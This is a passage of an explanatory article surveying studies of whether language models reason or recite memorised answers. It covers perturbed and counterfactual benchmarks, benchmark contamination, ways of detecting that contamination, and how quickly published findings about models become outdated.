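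The researchers also tested a stronger hypothesis, that the models recall a stored answer instead of reasoning. The wrong answers on the fictitious documents were rarely the correct answers for the real documents, so stored answers were not the main cause of the errors. The last column of the table supports this conclusion, since accuracy also fell somewhat on questions where a recalled answer would still have been right.

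But recall could still have raised the scores on the real documents. A model might recognise the Apollo program by its names and dates and remember the answer, or use what it remembers to check its reasoning. With every name and date changed, little remains to trigger the memory, so the model would lose this help without giving the old answer. Rare recall on the fictitious documents is therefore weak evidence of how often it happened on the real ones.

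Tighidet and colleagues avoided the main statistical problems in the original *GSM-Symbolic* study by comparing each question with its own fictitious versions and by resampling whole documents to calculate the margins of error.

### When the old method no longer works

A model could pass all the tests so far by using a fixed method for each familiar kind of problem. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can detect when a method stops working. It uses 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a public set of competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, a simple edit and a hard edit, changing the text as little as possible. Both edits change the answer, but the original method still works after the simple edit and fails after the hard one.

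One problem is about a round table. The original and the hard edit below are shortened from the dataset, and the simple edit was added for illustration.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random. What is the probability that the three sat in consecutive seats? | 10/120 = 1/12 |
| Simple edit | The same, with twelve people. | 12/220 = 3/55 |
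| Hard edit | Ten people sit at the table, and three are chosen to present in a specific order. What is the probability that the first sat next to the second, and the second next to the third? | 20/720 = 1/36 |

In the original question, there are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, and ten of these are groups of neighbours, one for each person in the middle. With twelve people, the same method gives 12 out of 220. In the hard edit, order matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. The second presenter must be the one in the middle, so there are ten choices for that person and two ways to order the neighbours, which gives 20 out of 720.

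Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred that the three presenters must sit together, but it did not account for the second presenter having to sit in the middle and gave the original problem's answer, 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without access to code, because a short search program can solve many of the problems. Six of the models show the range of results (accuracy in percent):

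| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple edits did little harm to most models, but MetaMath lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. We can find out why because 164 of the 279 problems come from the training part of MATH, which developers may use freely, and 115 come from the test part, which they are supposed to leave out of training. If a model has memorised training problems, simple edits should lower its accuracy on the 164 but not on the 115.

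MetaMath fits this prediction closely. Its accuracy on problems from the training part fell from 32.3 to 7.3 percent, or from 53 problems solved to 12, while its accuracy on those from the test part rose from 5.2 to 7.8 percent. Once the numbers changed, it did no better on problems from the training part than on the others. Llama 3.1 8B shows a milder version of the pattern, falling from 45.1 to 35.4 percent on the training part and rising from 24.4 to 26.1 percent on the test part. The accuracy of o1-mini, a stronger model, barely changed on the training part, going from 93.9 to 93.3 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.5 points on the training part and 7.0 on the test part, so memorised training problems don't explain its drop, unless it had been trained on the test part too.

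This comparison is more informative than the overall drop because the same people edited both sets of problems in the same way. If the simple edits had made the problems harder, accuracy should have fallen on both.

The hard edits are more difficult to interpret. They lowered every model's accuracy, but the students were told to write problems that need deeper understanding. For example, the students raised the degree of polynomials or made numbers too large for checking every case. Even a model that had never seen the originals would be somewhat less accurate on these problems. The drop for o1-mini was also similar on the test part (17.4 points) and the training part (14.6 points), whereas memorising the training problems would have produced a larger drop on the training part.

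To look for memorisation more directly, the researchers read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40 percent) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25 percent) to what they call a new form of memorisation, in which a model applies a method it has learned without checking that it still fits. With samples this small, the true shares could be quite different. The 95 percent confidence interval for o1-mini runs from roughly 20 to 64 percent.

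The round-table mistake looks more like a misapplied heuristic than memorisation, because the model did work through the new problem. A careless reader could make the same mistake without having seen the original. The researchers also found that putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could make models do worse on the hard edit, so an example can mislead a model regardless of what it has memorised.

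### Taking away the right option

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Bedi and colleagues replaced the right option in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. All six models tested lost accuracy on the 68 edited questions. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 dropping about 9 percentage points and o3-mini about 16, while Llama 3.3 70B dropped about 38.

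A model that recognises the right option by its association with certain symptoms would fail on the edited questions. A model that has learned a different shortcut from ordinary exams, that "none of the other answers" is usually wrong, might also fail.

The edit also makes the questions harder. Test-takers must now be sure that every remaining option is wrong, rather than just see that one option fits best, and in medicine a second-best treatment is often still defensible. Giving both versions to doctors would show how much of the drop comes from this. The sample is also small, so a drop of nine points on 68 questions is a net loss of only six answers.

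### Simple questions, sixteen times over

By late 2026, the best models get nearly all simple questions right on the first try, so the remaining question is how consistently they do it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for this, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

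The main results use three measures:

- Pass@1 is the share of single answers that are right.
- Family pass@4 is the share of families that a model solves at least once in four tries.
- Family pass⁴ is the share of families that it solves every time. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, this requires 16 right answers, four to each of the four prompts.

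The difference between family pass@4 and family pass⁴ is the Family Reliability Gap. Each model answered every prompt six times. The usual estimate of the chance of four right answers is the share of the 15 possible sets of four attempts that contain no errors. If five of the six answers are right, only 5 of the 15 sets qualify, so a single wrong answer among a family's 24 reduces its credit by two thirds.

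The top five of the 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right (pass@1). They got at least one of four answers right in every family (family pass@4), but on average got all four right in only 85.8 percent of families (family pass⁴). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 percent on pass@1 and 92.4 percent on family pass⁴. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent on family pass⁴, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass⁴ ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 points.

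These gaps may look like a sign that small changes in wording confuse the models, but random errors would also produce them. Suppose that a model gets each answer right with probability 0.97, independently of all the others. It then gets one answer to each of the four prompts right with probability

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885,

and four answers to each of them with probability

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.614.

This model would have a gap of almost 39 points even if it were not sensitive to wording at all. For Astra, the same calculation gives 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70, or a gap of about 30 points. Astra's measured gap is 7.6 points, so independent errors would more than account for it.

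The real gap is smaller because the errors are not independent. Astra got about 72 of 3,264 answers wrong, or 2.2 percent. Scattered at random, these errors would spoil a large share of the 136 families, so they must be concentrated in a few. If Astra always got a given prompt right or always got it wrong, and the failing prompts fell at random among the families, its expected score would be 0.978⁴ ≈ 0.915, close to the measured 0.924. The scores are consistent with Astra repeatedly failing a small number of prompts, though other mixtures of repeated and occasional errors would fit too.

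Family pass⁴ is a reasonable measure for someone who needs a system to work every time, but a low score doesn't show whether wording matters. The score can be low because a model fails one variant six times out of six and never fails the other three, in which case it is reacting to something in that variant. It can also be low because the model is unreliable and fails each of the four now and then. To distinguish these cases, one would have to compare how often the answers to one prompt differ between attempts with how much accuracy differs between the variants in a family.

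Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the prompts include an image and 228 are text only. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, including 31 percent from misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23 percent from miscounted objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. If a model misperceives the mugs, its error rate is weak evidence of whether it has learned to count.

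The exam also overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. People also made mistakes on the seed questions. At least three of four human raters had to get each one right, and Faisal gives their average accuracy as 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the best models' score on the full set.

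Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

### Fifty findings, tested again

Most of the models in *MATH-Perturb* and the medical study are now well out of date. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) examined how quickly results about language models age by repeating the tests behind 50 widely cited findings. Each test was run on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and a trend line was fitted to show how the effect changed with release date.

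They then took the trend line's value for the effect on September 30, 2026, and divided it by the effect's size in the original paper. A result of 1 means the effect is as strong as before, and 0 means it is gone. They count a finding as expired at 0.2 or less. One of the original papers found in 2023 that 55 percent of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. That finding has expired, because the trend line has reached 11 percent, a fifth of the original figure.

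| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Five of the nine findings about reasoning have expired. Across all topics, the expired findings include failures to count letters, to do arithmetic in bases other than ten and to find facts in the middle of long texts. Weakened findings include trouble with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, such as who wrote a book and where that person was born. They also include the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" can't name A when asked about B. The findings that persist or have grown stronger are mostly about preferences and judgement. For example, models that grade text now favour their own writing more than before.

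Findings that faded lasted about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The tendency to overcomplicate simple mathematical problems was mostly gone about six weeks after the finding was published. Academic publishing often takes longer than that. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) cites a paper from April 2026 that tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some exam questions.

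Whether a finding counts as expired depends on the trend across all 20 models, and Queen and Zou note that the effect can remain strong in some of them. On the scrambled AIME problems, for example, the change barely affected one group of models but halved another group's accuracy.

The retest also can't show why a failure went away. Queen and Zou used the same set-ups as the original papers, and developers may have noticed the widely cited failures and trained newer models on those questions or many similar ones. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may have learned to count letters or just memorised that answer. Such training is unlikely to explain the finding that faded within six weeks, because developers would hardly have had time to respond.

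## Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Adding in base nine instead of base ten is a simple counterfactual task. You still add column by column, but you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 27 + 35 in base ten, you first add 7 + 5 to get twelve, which is one ten and two ones, so you write 2, carry 1 and get 62. In base nine, twelve is one nine and three ones, so you write 3, carry 1 and get 63. A model that has learned column addition in a general form should manage both sums, but one that has stored base-ten sums, or learned a procedure that only works in base ten, will tend to answer 62 both times.

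A model could also fail because it hasn't learned what "base nine" means. Researchers therefore add a comprehension check, an easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes after 8 (in base nine, 10). If a model passes the check and still gets the sums wrong, unfamiliarity with the term is less likely to be the cause.

Even then, the gap between the two scores doesn't prove that the model relied on memory, because an unpractised rule may be harder. Most adults know by heart that 7 + 5 is 12, but in base nine they would have to work out how many nines are in twelve. They would probably make more mistakes, although they understand addition. Better evidence comes from comparing rules that are equally hard but not equally common.

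### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave 11 such tasks to four models of the time. Six of the tasks show the range of results for GPT-4 when the prompt told it to think step by step (accuracy in percent):

| Task | What changes | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
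| Work out what a Python program does | positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | the premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | a trio needs exactly two cards with the same number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
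| Name a note in a famous melody | a key other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

Difficulty does not easily explain the chess result. The pieces move as usual, and GPT-4 correctly stated the new positions of the knights and bishops every time. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50 percent, and GPT-4's 53.6 percent is close enough to that to be due to chance. GPT-4 probably relied on familiarity with ordinary openings.

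The melody result is weaker evidence because a musician might first recall the tune in its usual key and then shift the note, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues point this out, but add that needing the extra step may be a sign of overfitting to the usual key.

With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 scored 60.2 percent on addition in base eight and 38.6 percent in base nine. Without the prompt, the gap was wider, at 82.3 against 23.4 percent. Base eight is hardly any easier, since with random digits, a column in base b produces a carry (b − 1)/(2b) of the time, which is about 44 percent in both bases. But programmers use base eight, so it is probably much more common in the training data.

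Wu and colleagues also tested longer numbers. Going from two digits to four lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 98.2 to 83.4 percent in base ten, and from 38.6 to 14.6 percent in base nine. They attribute the slower decline in base ten to memorisation. However, ordinary slips would also produce a steeper decline in base nine. If every column has the same chance of being right, doubling the number of columns squares the accuracy, and 0.386² is about 14.9 percent, close to the measured 14.6. The same calculation fits the three-digit sums less well, giving 24 percent where GPT-4 scored 32.

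GPT-4 got 88.4 percent of the two-digit sums in base nine right when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so GPT-4 must already have had much of what it needed to add in base nine but failed to use it when given only the instruction. This result fits the researchers' conclusion that one model can both reason and recite.

These four models are long out of date, and in their retest Queen and Zou list the trouble with other bases among the findings that no longer hold. A reasoning model can handle the unfamiliar rule by converting the numbers to base ten, adding them, and converting the answer back. For example, 27 and 35 in base nine are 25 and 32 in base ten. They add up to 57, which is 63 in base nine. This method relies on base-ten arithmetic, but it isn't a shortcut, because it gives the right answer for every sum.

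### Rare ciphers and unlikely sentences

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "cat" becomes "ecv", and you decode it by moving each letter back two places. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2.

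Frequency, unlike difficulty, can explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with a shift of 2 than with either 1 or 3. In a large collection of web text, the three most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. People use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and 13 is a convention on internet forums. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with each of these shifts and less than 3 percent with any other.

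GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80 percent of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32 percent of the time. It sorted numbers correctly 82 percent of the time in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, so reversing an order isn't hard in itself. Alphabetical order appears in the web text about 150 times as often as its reverse, whereas the two orders for numbers appear about equally often.

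The hidden message mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages that were likely English sentences and 13 percent of the unlikely ones. Many errors turned an odd word into a more plausible one. For example, a message about building "a bridge of their owl" came out as "a bridge of their own". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

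For someone who has mastered the cipher, the first factor on the right is zero for every message except the correct one, so it doesn't matter how common the message is. If a model is unsure of the cipher, several messages remain possible. Suppose the letters fit "owl" 20 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely in that sentence. The model will then answer "own". Preferring plausible sentences works for most real messages but fails for strange ones.

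A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Most of the gaps between common and rare tasks had closed. o1-preview correctly joined the second letters of a list of words 99.9 percent of the time, up from 3 percent for GPT-4. But it still decoded 92 percent of the most likely messages and only 47 percent of the least likely.

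Some of the gaps that had closed reappeared on harder questions. When all the words in a list started with the letter i, o1-preview did better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens to join the second letters of words than the first letters, with nearly the same accuracy. Near-perfect scores on both versions of a task can therefore hide a difference in how hard they are for the model. Developers have replaced o1-preview several times since, so its results don't show how the best models of late 2026 perform.

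### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023, three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m.

Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested whether GPT-3 could still solve letter-string analogies when the alphabet was scrambled. Suppose the new alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then t n j r should change to t n j q, because q now comes after r. A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j s. GPT-3 did poorly on such problems.

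Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, compared 136 people with three GPT models on analogy problems. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, and also made up alphabets of symbols. People answered 75 percent of the problems correctly on average and did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-4 averaged 45 percent, and its accuracy fell when letters were moved and again when symbols replaced them. In comprehension checks, however, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99 percent of the time and the previous letter at least 93 percent.

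Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), the psychologists who made the original claim, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the problem was counting. To use a scrambled alphabet, a model has to find each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 run code, which it used to look up the positions, it did about as well as people.

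This experiment shows that GPT-4 could solve the problems with help, but it does not show that trouble with counting caused the earlier failures. The version without code had to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well, so either the code or the written reasoning could have caused the improvement. The comprehension checks are also some evidence against the counting explanation, since GPT-4 could find a letter's neighbours when that was all it had to do. But an analogy requires several such steps, and the version without code had to do them all without writing anything down.

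Lewis and Mitchell's next study included a task without any alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used grids of numbers with one cell missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. Their variants either moved the blank to another cell or replaced the digits with symbols (accuracy in percent):

| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols |
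|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Trouble with finding letters in a list can't explain GPT-4's drop here, and GPT-4 could also locate the blank in all nine positions. The drop may be related to how language models produce text one token at a time. When the blank is in the last cell, the answer continues the pattern, but when it is in the middle, the model has to work backwards from later cells. The prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer, and Lewis and Mitchell didn't try step-by-step prompts or reasoning models, so their results cover what GPT-4 could do without writing out its working.

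People were robust only on the easier letter problems. When a problem had an extra twist, such as a string with every letter doubled, their average fell to 36 percent (GPT-4's was 27 percent), and they did much worse with symbols than with letters. The scoring also treats some defensible answers as wrong. A person who changes i j k l to i j k e may have applied the rule "replace the last letter with e". In the first study, such alternative rules accounted for 39 percent of the human errors in a sample and 22 percent of GPT-4's.

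### How well people transfer what they know

The instructions for these puzzles tell people which alphabet to use. Without such guidance, people often fail to notice that something they already know applies to a new problem. In 1980, Gick and Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough would also destroy the healthy tissue in its way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About 10% of students solved the problem without the story, about 30% solved it after reading the story, and about 75% solved it when the researchers also hinted that the story might help.

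Most of the students who read the story could therefore use its structure, but many didn't notice that it applied. Similarly, examples in the prompt brought out an ability in base nine that GPT-4 didn't show with the instruction alone.

What people notice in a problem depends on their expertise. In 1981, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked physics students to sort textbook problems. Beginners grouped them by the objects involved, such as springs or inclined planes, while advanced students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. People who pay attention to surface details may therefore still be learning the underlying structure.

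People do transfer some knowledge easily. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026), both children and adults applied what they knew about analogies to unfamiliar domains, but the language models tested did not. A fair comparison has to give people and models the same hints and a similar chance to work through the problem. Wu and colleagues expected people to cope with the changed rules in their tasks if they had enough time, but did not test this on people.

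### Rules stated and rules inferred

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, measured separately how well models apply a new rule and how well they discover it. They took calculations from GSM8K solutions and changed arithmetic in nine ways. For instance, the plus sign might mean multiplication, 5 might be added to every result, or every number's digits might be reversed. The model saw solved examples, a description of the rule, or both. A program generates new questions for every test, so models can't have memorised the answers.

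Ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about 20 percent of the questions, so a model that ignores the new rule would score about 20. Four of the models show the effect of stating the rule (accuracy in percent):

| Model | 8 examples, no rule | 512 examples, no rule | Rule, no examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.4 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
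| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |

All of these models except GPT-5 did better with one sentence stating the rule than with 512 examples of it. GPT-5, the strongest of them, is now more than a year old.

O'Brien and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5 72B's wrong answers into those that were correct in ordinary arithmetic and those that were wrong under both the old and the new rule. With more examples, the model usually reverted to ordinary arithmetic less often and made more unsuccessful attempts at the new rule. But it still reverted often when the rule was to swap or reverse digits, even after 512 examples.

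These reversions are more informative than a low score, because they show which rule the model was using. They don't show whether it remembered the particular sum or calculated it in the usual way, since both would give the same answer. The researchers describe the reversions as reliance on memorised knowledge, but the model may have fallen back on a general procedure for ordinary arithmetic.

Specialised training seems to strengthen this tendency. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7 percent, while the version with extra training in mathematics scored 20.4 percent, about what it would get by ignoring the examples. Training on some of the changed rules didn't help much with the others. When the researchers fine-tuned the ordinary version on eight rules and tested it on the ninth, it clearly improved only when the ninth rule was to put a minus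 sign in front of the result.

Some of the errors may come from unclear rules. One sample prompt, for a world in which the digits 1 and 7 swap places, gives 10 × 3 = 210. But the swap is supposed to apply to the result as well as the question, so the answer should be 270. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that more than one rule can fit the examples, and they did not test how well people do on the same tasks.

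### New games mistaken for old ones

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, goes further and gives the player no rules. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to find out by trial and error what each action does and how to win. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models repeatedly mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook one game about key combinations for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its actions acting on that mistake.

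Success could also reinforce a mistake. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game on the theory that clicking teleports its character, but the game was about pushing and matching shapes. It kept the theory on the second level and got stuck. The theory was like the predictors from the modulo-5 example, which fit all the training pairs and fail on the next one.

At the time, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. These scores make the models look worse than a simple count of completed levels would. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. Later levels also count for more under the formula in *Schema* (2026). In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1/21,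 so a model that completes only that level, with twice as many actions as a person, scores (1/2)² × 1/21, or about 1.2 percent.

Part of the difficulty is visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules. The rewritten games aren't exact equivalents, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout.

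Scores had risen a great deal by July 2026. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent alone on the 25 public games, and 85.1 percent inside a harness, software that organises the model's work and gives it tools and a memory. The harness has the model write a small program that predicts the result of each action, and correct the program whenever a prediction is wrong. A model that mistakes a new game for Breakout should find out quickly, because its program will predict a bounce that doesn't happen.

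The model's weights are the same with and without the harness, so its low score without the harness didn't reflect a fixed limit on what it could work out. But anyone building a harness can study the public games and tailor it to them. The foundation keeps 55 other games for its own evaluations and another 55 for competitions, and only a run on games like those can rule out such tailoring.

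## New questions that no model can have seen

Secret games are useful because nobody can tailor a system to them in advance. Researchers can get the same benefit with any benchmark by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty after a developer has collected a model's training data. The model then has to rely on skills it has learned, because it can't have memorised the answers.

Suppose a model can work out a share a of the questions. It also remembers the answers to a share m of the old ones, whether or not it could have worked them out. Its accuracy is then

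old questions: a + m(1 − a)

new questions: a

and the accuracy drop is m(1 − a). If a model can solve half of the questions and remembers 20 percent of the old answers, it drops by 10 points. If it can solve 95 percent and remembers just as many, it drops by only 1 point, because it rarely needs its memory. A small drop therefore shows that a model doesn't depend on stored answers, but it doesn't show that the training data was free of them. For that, researchers have to look for traces of the old questions.

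### Three ways to detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a benchmark is to search its training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) from the benchmark. A long match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But few developers publish their training data, and the search misses paraphrases.

A match with the training data can also mislead, because it may come from a test's source material rather than its questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, searched the public training data of the open-weight model OLMo 2 for 13-grams from ANLI, a test made of sentence pairs. They found matches for the opening text of 72 percent of the items in the first part of ANLI, because those texts come from Wikipedia, but almost none for the second sentences, which people wrote for the test.

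The second way is to measure how likely a model considers the text of the benchmark. Language models give a probability to each possible next token, and text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities. The average log-likelihood per character is

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters. For a question of 100 characters and 25 tokens, this is −0.17 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and −0.03 if it gives every token 0.9. Plain or familiar wording also raises the score, so a high value is not proof that the model saw the question.

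The third way is to give a model the start of a question and see whether it can complete it word for word. This works even if the developer publishes neither the data nor the probabilities. But the missing text must be hard to guess. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each test item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On tasks with sentence pairs, it was right 43 to 70 percent of the time, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, its accuracy fell to between 23 and 35 percent.

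A correct answer without any working is weaker evidence of contamination. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made three reasoning models answer before writing any working. In English, French and Chinese, the models could solve around a fifth of a set of GSM8K problems this way, but they rarely solved the harder AIME problems. The models may have remembered the easy answers or calculated them without writing out the steps, and Liu and colleagues found signs of both.

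### A second GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Scale AI compared GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model. They took the idea from an earlier study that had rebuilt the image test ImageNet.

The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one with the same number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers threw out any problem with conflicting answers. This and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The answers were still slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the two sets match. *GSM-Symbolic* made no such correction to its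 templates.

Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and asked them to find the new one. People were right 21.8 percent of the time, and guessing would give 20 percent.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes for each set. On average, these people solved 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference. This is the weakest check, because such early models solve very few problems of either kind.

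The largest accuracy drop was 8 percentage points, though Zhang and colleagues had reported 13 in an earlier version of the paper. With more than 1,200 questions in each set, the difference between two scores near 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain an 8-point drop. Nearly all of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The best models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both sets.

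Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them. By the formula above, a 6-point drop with a = 0.5 means the model had memorised about 12 percent of the old answers. A model with 95 percent accuracy that had memorised the same share would drop by only 0.6 points, which is too little for GSM1k to detect. The best models may therefore have seen GSM8K too. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they think it unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone.

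To test whether contamination caused the drops, the researchers calculated each model's log-likelihood per character on the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned the old questions a higher likelihood tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives this figure as a squared correlation, but the body of the paper gives it as the correlation itself.) The relationship is modest and has several clear exceptions. Mixtral-8x22b assigned the lowest likelihood of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned the highest, but their drops were similar. The Llemma models assigned the questions a high likelihood and had almost no drop. Their developers had searched the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, so a little contamination doesn't necessarily raise the score.

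One of the models with the largest drops, a version of Mistral given extra mathematics training, assigned a fairly low likelihood to the benchmark's questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting similar problems for training or by releasing whichever version scores best. Either practice can lead a model to do worse on new questions even if it has memorised none of the old ones.

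Once new questions are published, later models can be trained on them. The researchers promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so it may be in the training data of more recent models.

### Finishing the question from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the completion test to the Qwen2.5 models, released in September 2024. One problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question exactly and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, produced a different question, about divisors.

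This problem is from MATH-500, a selection of 500 test problems from MATH. The table shows how often each model could complete a problem word for word from its first 60 percent (figures in percent):

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
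| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

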